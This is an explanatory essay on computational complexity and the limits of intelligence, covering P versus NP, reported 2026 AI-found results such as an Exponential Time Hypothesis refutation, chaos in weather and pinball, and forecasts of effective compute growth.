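P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a polynomial number of steps, such as *n*² or *n*³ for an input of length *n*, even in the worst case. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

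The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Suppose Facebook wants to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. If someone proposes a group, a computer only has to check 44,850 pairs. But three billion users form more than 10^2,200 possible groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

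Another example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes every bracket true in a formula such as (*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *a* or *c* or *d*). Each bracket contains three variables, some of them negated. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. The general problem of finding groups of mutual friends is also NP-complete, as are tens of thousands of others.

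On a computer that does a billion steps per second, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps finishes in a millisecond when *n* = 100, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs 40 trillion years. But P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is only a rough guide to what is tractable. Trying every group of 300 Facebook users takes about *n*^300 steps, where *n* is the total number of users. That is a polynomial, but no computer could finish the search.

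### A computer the size of the Earth and 310 switches

Hans Bremermann applied his speed limit, *Mc*²/*h*, to a computer with the mass of the Earth and got about 10^75 bits per second. Over ten billion years, or 3 × 10^17 seconds, that computer would process about 10^92 bits. Gorelik credits the cyberneticist Ross Ashby with first emphasising, in the 1960s, how much such a limit matters for the study of complex systems.

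A panel of 310 on-off switches has 2^310 settings, which is about 2 × 10^93. Even if testing a setting took only one bit, the computer could not have tried them all. A machine a million times heavier could manage only about 20 more switches, because 2^20 is about a million. The best quantum method for blind search needs roughly the square root of the number of trials, so a quantum computer could at most double the number of switches, to a little over 600.

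The calculation assumes that no method is better than testing complete settings. If each switch controlled its own lamp and the aim was to light every lamp, a person could do it in at most 310 flips. Whether a problem is intractable therefore depends on both the size of its search space and whether it has any structure that an algorithm can use.

### From AIXI to Pac-Man

No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter designed AIXItl, a version that is computable in principle but still out of reach in practice. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps before every action.

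Each of these programs outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. Some programs could greatly overestimate the reward, so AIXItl admits only those it has proved never overestimate. It then takes the action from the admitted program with the highest estimate. This guarantees that AIXItl does at least as well as any other agent that fits the same limits and has such a proof.

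AIXItl is computable, but it is as useless in practice as AIXI. Each action takes time of order *t* · 2^*l*, because there are about 2^*l* programs to run. If *l* is 100 bits and *t* is a million steps, choosing one action would take about 18 trillion years at the peak speed of a B200 chip.

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness and colleagues (2011) made two main changes to build a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. Their agent considers only rules that predict the next bit from the most recent ones, rather than all short programs. These rules form a tree that determines how far back to look in each case. The agent also samples possible futures at random, concentrating on the promising ones, rather than weighing them all.

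"A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation" describes an agent that predicts each bit by averaging over many trees, each of which bases its prediction on the most recent bits. There are more than 2^600 such trees that look back at most ten bits, too many to evaluate one by one. But the trees overlap in a regular way, so a recursive formula can average over all of them with about ten updates per bit. The agent learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze, all without being given the rules.

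Using trees makes the agent faster but limits what it can learn. A tree that looks back a fixed distance cannot capture a pattern that depends on anything earlier, and it cannot represent most programs compactly. Hutter's guarantees about AIXI cover all computable environments, while this agent learns well only in environments that suit its trees.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

Because nobody has proved that P and NP differ, researchers often rely on stronger assumptions about how hard particular problems are. One of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis from 1999, is that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* greater than zero.

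OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm's running time is a polynomial multiplied by:

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every fixed *c*. The *O* means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found a similar algorithm on 16 October, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output.

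Many results about how hard other problems are relied on the hypothesis and have lost that support, although they may still be true. The algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of *n* cities) or Subset Sum (deciding whether some of *n* numbers add up to a given total), because translating either into 3-SAT adds so many variables that it cancels the gain.

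The refutation doesn't make 3-SAT easier in practice, because a smaller exponent can still be enormous. The table compares several growth rates at *n* = 10,000, with logarithms to base 2.

| Running time | Steps at *n* = 10,000 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| *n*^2.25 | 10^9 | Best possible growth rate for multiplying *n* × *n* matrices |
| *n*³ | 10^12 | Ordinary method for the same task |
| 2^(*n*/log *n*) | 3.5 × 10^226 | Hypothetical subexponential algorithm |
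| 2^(*n*/2) | 1.4 × 10^1,505 | Roughly the best known method for Subset Sum |
| 2^*n* | 2 × 10^3,010 | Trying every setting of *n* switches |

Replacing 2^*n* with 2^(*n*/log *n*) cuts the exponent from 10,000 to about 750, but the Earth-sized computer would still fall short by a factor of more than 10^130.

OpenAI's bound is weaker than 2^(*n*/log *n*). If its hidden constant were 1, its exponent at *n* = 10,000 would be about 10,200, which is worse than the 10,000 for trying every setting. The bound would beat exhaustive search only above 65,536 variables.

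The real constants are much less favourable. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the refutation paper's parameters to calculate when its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the version with the best bound, the input must have at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the bracketed groups in the formula). That number has 39,457 digits, compared with about 81 for the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could store such an input. The refutation is a major result about how running time grows in the limit, but it makes no difference to any formula that anyone will ever need to solve.

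### Linear programming

In November, OpenAI solved another open problem by publishing a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. A linear program finds the best values for several quantities under limits that are all simple sums, such as how much of each product a factory should make with the labour and materials it has. Polynomial algorithms have existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they need depends on how many digits the numbers contain. For a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts counts this among the two big open problems in optimization.

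OpenAI also solved the other problem, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, but the answer was less encouraging for the simplex method, the classic way of solving linear programs. A linear program's constraints define a many-sided solid, usually in many dimensions, and one of its corners gives the best solution. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges. The conjecture held that a reasonably short path joins any two corners, with a length that is at most some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. OpenAI's disproof means that on some solids, a simplex path from a badly placed corner must be extremely long whichever edges it follows. Companies have still used the simplex method successfully for decades, because their problems rarely resemble the worst case.

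### Limits that AI proved

Other results in 2026 established barriers rather than removing them. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a language model, takes *n*³ multiplications by the ordinary method. Better methods had gradually lowered the exponent. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post by Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that Google DeepMind got it below 2.37117 in August and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. In November, OpenAI proved that any method needs at least (*n*^2.25)/2 multiplications or divisions, so the exponent is exactly 2.25.

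The ordinary method of multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices uses 10^12 multiplications. The proven minimum is 5 × 10^8, so no exact method covered by the proof can reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000. The proof covers methods that treat each entry as a whole number or fraction and only add, subtract, multiply and divide. It doesn't cover methods that manipulate the individual bits of the numbers, or networks that use fewer or smaller matrices.

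The faster method may also save no time at practical sizes. Suppose it takes a million times *n*^2.25 steps while the ordinary method takes *n*³. It then saves time only when *n* is above 10^8. A matrix of that size has 10^16 entries and would fill 20 petabytes at 16 bits per entry. Computer scientists call methods that are faster only at impractically large sizes "galactic algorithms".

The other new barrier separates two similar quantities. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, both combine products with one entry from each row and column, but the determinant subtracts some of the products and the permanent adds them all. If an entry of 1 means that a worker can do a job and 0 means that they can't, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. With 20 workers and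 20 jobs, there are 2.4 × 10^18 products to add. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes about *n*³ steps for an *n* × *n* matrix.

In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. He defined VP as, roughly, the polynomials that a computer can evaluate with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, and VNP as a larger class whose hardest members include the permanent. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP and VNP differ. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound on the number of operations as 2^(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))), where Ω means "at least some constant times".

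This lower bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it grows slowly. If the constant is 1, the bound for a matrix with 100 rows is fewer than 6,000 operations, although the matrix has 10,000 entries. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best known method takes about 2^*n* operations. For the same matrix, that is about 10^30. The number of operations actually required could be anywhere between these figures.

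### P versus NP is still open

VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP but does not imply it, because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including every neural network, and he sees no good approach. He also reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems it received before the October release.

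A reader, Patrick, objected in the comments on Fortnow's post that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months, and that many problems once seemed just as hopeless. The objection has some weight, because Fortnow admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years. Fortnow's argument is good evidence that current methods are not close, but much weaker evidence about what will happen over a whole lifetime.

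Whether P equals NP might matter less in practice than the question's fame suggests. As Fortnow points out, even if they are equal, the algorithms for NP problems could be too slow to use. If they differ, software could still solve most of the cases people care about.

### Is complexity a bar to superhuman AI?

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern responds to writers who have argued that computational complexity will keep AI from becoming much more capable than people. Gwern thinks nearly every step of their argument is wrong. They reason that most important tasks belong to hard complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. On this view, slightly larger cases bring slightly larger rewards, which add up to small effects on the world.

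Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but programs have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities. For 1,904,711 places around the world, a program found a tour at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. Blind search fails on logical formulas with 310 variables, but a planning program by Jussi Rintanen solved one with 19.89 million variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into a formula.

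Modern solvers do this with conflict-driven clause learning. The solver tries values for some variables until it reaches a contradiction, identifies which choices caused it, and adds a clause that rules out that combination in the rest of the search. One failure can therefore eliminate a vast number of settings. Fortnow expects no version of the October algorithm to ever beat this method on practical problems.

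An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow barcodes on the floor, so its owner doesn't need to solve vision in general.

Gwern's other main point is that a small advantage can be enough. Chess is far too large to solve completely, for people and machines alike. In 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358, and the world champion Magnus Carlsen had peaked at 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of:

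1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 0.94

If we ignore draws and treat this as the chance of winning a game, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Advantages also build up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, compared with 13% for one that is right 98% of the time.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* fairly argues that complexity is still a decent heuristic, especially when the result concerns approximate answers to average cases. Cryptography is the clearest example, because its designers choose problems whose typical cases are hard, and a key that is 99% correct is normally useless. Fortnow asks what P = NP would let us do today, besides breaking codes, that we can't already do with other methods.

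Approximation also has limits. In October OpenAI proved the unique games conjecture, which determines how good an approximation can be for many problems. One is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and earlier work had shown that guaranteeing any more would be NP-hard if the conjecture held. An ASI could still do better on most real networks, but it could not guarantee a better result on every network in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

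Some tasks have already been solved perfectly, so more intelligence cannot improve the result. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which researchers solved in 2007. He has also argued that if P and NP differ, better solutions to the hardest problems will come from more hardware, not more intelligence. The history of SAT solvers is evidence against this, since conflict-driven clause learning improved them through a better algorithm rather than faster hardware.

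Gwern's essay refutes the claim that complexity theory guarantees weak AI. No theorem puts the limit of practical problem-solving at or near human ability, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at that limit. But the essay's examples are tasks where good shortcuts have been found, so they don't show how large an advantage AI can gain on tasks where nobody has found one.

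### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), apply complexity to the making of AI instead of its use. They argue that nobody can create a system with human-like intelligence by training it on data about human behaviour, because the learning problem itself is intractable.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She has to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. If there are ten possible behaviours and two are appropriate, chance is 20%, and a program that manages 21% might be good enough. These conditions seem generous, so a proof that the task is still intractable would be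 striking.

The proof works by reduction. It shows that a fast learning method that worked on any examples would also give a fast solution to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, we are given example inputs with yes-or-no answers and guaranteed that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. We have to determine which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had such a learning method, she could run it on these examples and check whether the resulting program beat chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable on standard assumptions, no such method exists.

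Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the gap. The reduction needs a learning method that works on examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, but Dr. Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, someone's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have regular patterns at every scale. A method could therefore succeed on human behaviour and fail on Perfect-vs-Chance.

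To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The mathematics doesn't change, so the argument would also prove that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, even though neural networks have been learning to do so since 2012. It would apply equally to the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

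Proving that a problem is hard in the worst case doesn't prove that a specific case is hard. 3-SAT is NP-complete, but a particular formula may still be easy to solve. Likewise, van Rooij and colleagues have shown that every fast learning method fails on some source of examples, but they have not shown that human behaviour is such a source.

Guerzhoy considers repairing the proof by basing it on the algorithms that people carry out. If a person encrypts messages with a secret key, no learner could predict the results from the messages alone. But this behaviour is unusual, and a system that couldn't predict it would not seem any less human-like, since other people can't predict it either. A proper repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns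 over others. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn quickly from photographs because their design assumes that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands. It is also hard to believe that the theorem describes human behaviour, because language models do far better than chance across a wide range of ordinary situations. Van Rooij and colleagues regard current systems as "decoys" that only look human-like. They may be right about how the systems work, but their theorem requires only that a system's behaviour meet a low standard.

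Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like intelligence is tractable to learn, and engineers may never find the right inductive biases. The human brain achieves general intelligence on 20 watts, but that doesn't prove anyone can recover such intelligence from records of what people do, because evolution built the brain's biases over hundreds of millions of years.

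## How much can intelligence achieve without new data and experiments?

Even with a fast algorithm for every problem, an AI would still need information about the world. A weather forecaster has to know the current state of the atmosphere, and a chemist has to know how molecules react. A more intelligent system can learn more from the same observations, but how much more depends on the subject and on what the observations contain.

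### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes, even if the system follows exact laws with no randomness.

Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If the initial error is *e*, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, the forecast lasts:

*t* = 2 log₂(*E*/*e*) days

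Instruments a thousand times more accurate would divide *e* by 1,000, which would add 2 log₂ 1,000 days, or about 20. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20 days.

Real weather allows less than this, because small-scale errors grow faster. An error in the position of a continent-sized weather system takes days to double, while an error in a single thundercloud may take an hour or less. The small errors then spread to larger scales, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained in 1969.

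To see the effect, suppose a forecast lasts five days if we measure only features at least 1,000 kilometres wide. Each time we halve the size of the smallest features we measure, we gain some extra time, but only 0.63 times as much as the step before. (The standard theory of turbulence gives this ratio, which is 2^(−2/3).) However fine the measurements, the forecast can never last longer than:

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ...) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days

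A thousandfold improvement in detail, from features a kilometre wide to features a metre wide, would add about two hours to the forecast. The five days are only an illustration. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks.

AI Impacts, a research group, points out that the statistics of a chaotic system are often still predictable. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

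### An extra day of hurricane warning

Today's forecasts still fall short of the limit, but AI has recently brought them closer. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that predicts where a tropical cyclone will go, how strong it will get and how far its winds will extend. In a paper published in *Nature* in August, the team tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. Its three-day forecasts were, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would have taken about a decade at the usual rate of progress.

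The model gained the extra day by making better use of existing kinds of observation. It works on a coarse grid, with points 28 kilometres apart. Its developers don't fully understand how it predicts a storm's strength so well without finer detail. But it learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms, so it depended on decades of other people's measurements.

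DeepMind's hurricane model has also done well on new storms. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, as of early September, it had predicted this year's storm tracks better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted a landfall in the Florida Panhandle.

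In the simple model where errors double every two days, cutting the initial error by 29% would extend the forecast by one day. An extra day is valuable to someone evacuating a city, but it is a long way from forecasting next year's hurricanes. The forecasting model handles the remaining uncertainty by producing 1,000 possible futures for each storm. If the storm hits a city in 300 of them, forecasters can warn of a 30% risk.

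### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses a much simpler system to argue that chaos limits any intelligence. A ball moves without friction between three disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres. The gap between any two disks, *L*, is 5 centimetres. Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a small sideways distance *d*.

1. The disk is curved, so two paths a distance *d* apart strike it where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference is an angle of at least *d*/*R*.
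2. Reflection doubles that difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart.

Since 2*L*/*R* is 5, every bounce makes the uncertainty at least five times larger. Heninger starts with an uncertainty of 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces it has grown to 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one possible path hits the centre of a disk, another misses the disk.

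A player who could aim only to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of the ball by the fourth bounce. Aiming a million times more precisely would let the player track it for only eight or nine more bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents much further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

But good pinball players don't need to predict 12 bounces. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that score points and return it to the player, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a commenter replies that control usually means avoiding chaotic situations. Another, in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argues that intelligence is more about steering the world towards an outcome than predicting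 it.

Frequent corrections can also make up for poor predictions. Suppose a device could measure the ball after each bounce and nudge it back to within a millimetre of the intended path. On a nearly head-on bounce, the error would grow to about 5 millimetres, and the device would reduce it to one again. This could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely without anyone needing to know its position to within an atom's width.

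This requires a way to act on the system before the errors get too large. Nobody can steer a hurricane, and an AI that only watches a pinball game is still subject to Heninger's limit. But people can often simplify the problem, for example by building houses that withstand a hurricane whichever way it turns.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos prevented a superintelligence from making effective plans, it should prevent people from doing so too, yet people run airlines and eradicate diseases in the same chaotic world. Heninger's calculation sets a low limit on one kind of prediction, but doesn't estimate how much an agent could achieve by other means.

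### General relativity from a falling apple

Where a system isn't chaotic, the question is how much anyone can learn from a few observations. Yudkowsky's well-known story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that people learn far less than they could. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that transmits one bit per second. After six weeks, people have received about four million bits, which seem to form a picture. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By the third, scientists have worked out much of the physics of the universe the pictures come from, and their descendants eventually outwit the slow-thinking aliens who sent them.

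Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer. One bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits can single out at most one of about a million equally likely hypotheses. But an uncompressed colour image of 640 × 480 pixels contains over seven million bits, so the limit leaves plenty of room to improve on human performance.

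A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits carry no information about gravity. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on reveals almost nothing, despite containing a huge amount of data. Two or three frames might be enough to infer that the apple is a solid three-dimensional object and is accelerating, but frame 2,001 would add very little to the first 2,000.

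Newton's theory is also hard to find in a video of apples. It implies that apples attract each other, but the video shows them falling side by side without getting closer. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes an apple with billions of times more force. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

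Many other theories fit the video. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object, the Earth, about 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was even subtler, including a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit.

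More frames would not solve this problem. Suppose a description of general relativity is 50 bits longer than one of Newton's theory. A system that prefers simple theories, as AIXI does, would initially give general relativity about 10^−15 times the probability of Newton's theory. If both theories predict the same pixels, every new frame multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so the ratio stays at 10^−15 no matter how many frames the system sees. The ratio can change only if the system observes something for which the two theories predict different results.

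Part of the disagreement is about what it means to consider a theory. A system with enough computing power could list general relativity among millions of possible theories, as Yudkowsky suggests, but the list would be of little use to an engineer until some observation narrowed it down. titotal's last argument against reading too much into a picture is that both images in his article, an apple and a field of grass, were generated by software that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

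A real AI would start with much more than a webcam, including the published results of centuries of experiments. Some of those results have implications that nobody has noticed. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that had been known since the 1980s. Scientists took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. A more intelligent reader of the same journals might have realised it sooner, though confirming the idea would still have required laboratory work.

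### Does prediction get exponentially harder?

The future of a society is also hard to predict, and some writers infer from this that intelligence has sharply diminishing returns. They argue that predicting further ahead requires considering exponentially more possibilities and taking exponentially more measurements, so even a superintelligence would do only slightly better than people. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that these limits exist but doubts that people are close to them.

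His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers forecast political and economic events. The best forecasters, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Some spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. If forecasting three times as far ahead required exponentially more work, they should not have been able to do it.

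This is good evidence that most people are well below the ceiling, but it doesn't show where the ceiling is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the project, found that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away. A second threefold gain, from 300 days to 900, might therefore be much harder than the first.

Sotala also explains why experience helps in some jobs more than others. Research on expertise finds that weather forecasters become skilled, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers often don't. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a different situation each time and may never find out. An AI that received no feedback about its forecasts would have the same difficulty.

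### A tie between forecasters and bots

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it had been 20 points a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July from a different set of questions.

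The tie might mean that bots and people have both come close to the limit of what anyone can predict from public information. An analysis by Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, gives this idea some support. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. The benchmark gives forecasters that price. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August, 442 did worse than they would have done by copying the price, and none beat it by more than luck could explain. (With a threshold of 5%, luck alone would produce about 26 apparent winners in 527 tests.)

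But a market price combines the knowledge of many people, so it is much harder to beat than any one of them. The bots have also improved so quickly that they could soon overtake the professionals they are now tied with. If much stronger models are still tied with professionals in a few years, a ceiling will be the more likely explanation.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests thinking about these limits the way economists think about production. Economists ask how much output rises when a business adds one more worker or machine. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and what else the task needs. He lists five factors besides intelligence that can hold progress back.

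| Limiting factor | Example | What more intelligence could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells can take days or weeks to grow | Invent faster experiments, or learn more from each one |
| Need for data | Particle physicists lack the results to choose between theories | Help build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic | Predict only slightly further ahead |
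| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials must meet legal requirements | Improve the trial system, or make some trials unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

The shortage of data here is a shortage of experimental results, which is different from running out of text to train AI models on.

A drug search shows how intelligence and experiments can partly replace each other. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, each test takes a month, and a test can combine any of the compounds without interference.

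- A researcher who tests one compound at a time may need 1,023 tests, which take 85 years.
- A better method is to test half the compounds together, then half of whichever group contains the right one, and so on. This takes ten tests and ten months.
- Better still, the researcher can give each compound a different ten-digit binary number and run ten tests at once, one for each digit. Each test contains the compounds with a 1 in that position, so the ten results spell out the number of the right compound. This takes one month.

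Cleverer planning has cut the time by a factor of about 1,000. But no plan can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten yes-or-no results, for the same reason that 20 bits can't single out one hypothesis from more than about a million. Planning also can't make the bacteria respond in less than a month, although a new kind of test might.

Amodei thinks biology has a lot to gain from better planning and ideas. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, and he takes this as a sign that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. He believes that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. He has worked in the field, so this is an informed guess, but he also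 runs a company that sells AI.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

Survey evidence suggests that testing is already becoming the bottleneck for some scientists. Codreanu and colleagues questioned 637 scientists in the US and UK for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

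These are the scientists' own estimates. Research can also speed up even as the backlog grows. A laboratory that used to generate ten hypotheses a month and test them all might now generate 20 and test the most promising 12. Its backlog would grow by eight a month, but it would be testing more hypotheses than before, and better ones. The gain would be larger if AI could also run the experiments, as in Amodei's description of AI as a "virtual biologist" that directs laboratory robots or people.

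A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time. How long that would take is uncertain and probably differs for each technology.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have hardly studied this question. They have thought a great deal about how capable AI might become, but much less about how hard particular technologies are to build. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, making explicit assumptions about the AI, and estimating the time and resources the AI would need to build it. The only public example it knows of is Damon Binder's study of solar power in an economy with abundant robot labour, which found that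 energy production could double within weeks.

Calculations like these can be right long before anyone builds the machine. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that a rocket burning liquid fuel could go fast enough for space travel, while one burning gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later.

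## How far can AI improve before compute, money and research effort run short?

People have made similar calculations about AI itself. Many of them use effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If a new training method produces the same model with half as many operations, effective compute doubles even though the hardware hasn't changed.

### Ten times more every year

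Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors:

1.5 (better hardware) × 2.5 (more spending) × 3 (better algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to a factor of ten per year. After a decade, effective compute would be ten billion times greater. For each copy of a model that companies can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people.

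The hardware factor is the most reliable, because the computing power a dollar buys has grown at about this rate for six decades. Spending has grown at its current rate for only the last ten years or so, and it can't continue to for much longer. If the world spent $500 billion on AI hardware this year and spending then grew 2.5-fold every year, it would reach about $120 trillion after six years, roughly the annual output of the world economy.

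The algorithm factor is the hardest to measure. The figure of 3 comes largely from image recognition, where researchers have more than a decade of data. A newer estimate across many benchmarks is about 6, which would raise the total from 11.25 to 22.5.

If spending stopped growing and the other two factors kept growing at the same rates, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold per year, and a tenfold increase would take about 18 months. Using a slightly lower rate of fourfold per year, Genewein and colleagues estimate that a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. But companies might not spend less, because more advanced models may need much more computing power for each task.

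### What does ten times the compute buy?

One possibility is that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

Capability = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(effective compute)

Suppose *b* is 10 points on some index, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, the score rises 10 points a year. If effective compute instead grew by the same amount each year, the yearly gains would soon shrink. Going from one unit to two would add 3 points, but going from nine to ten would add less than half a point.

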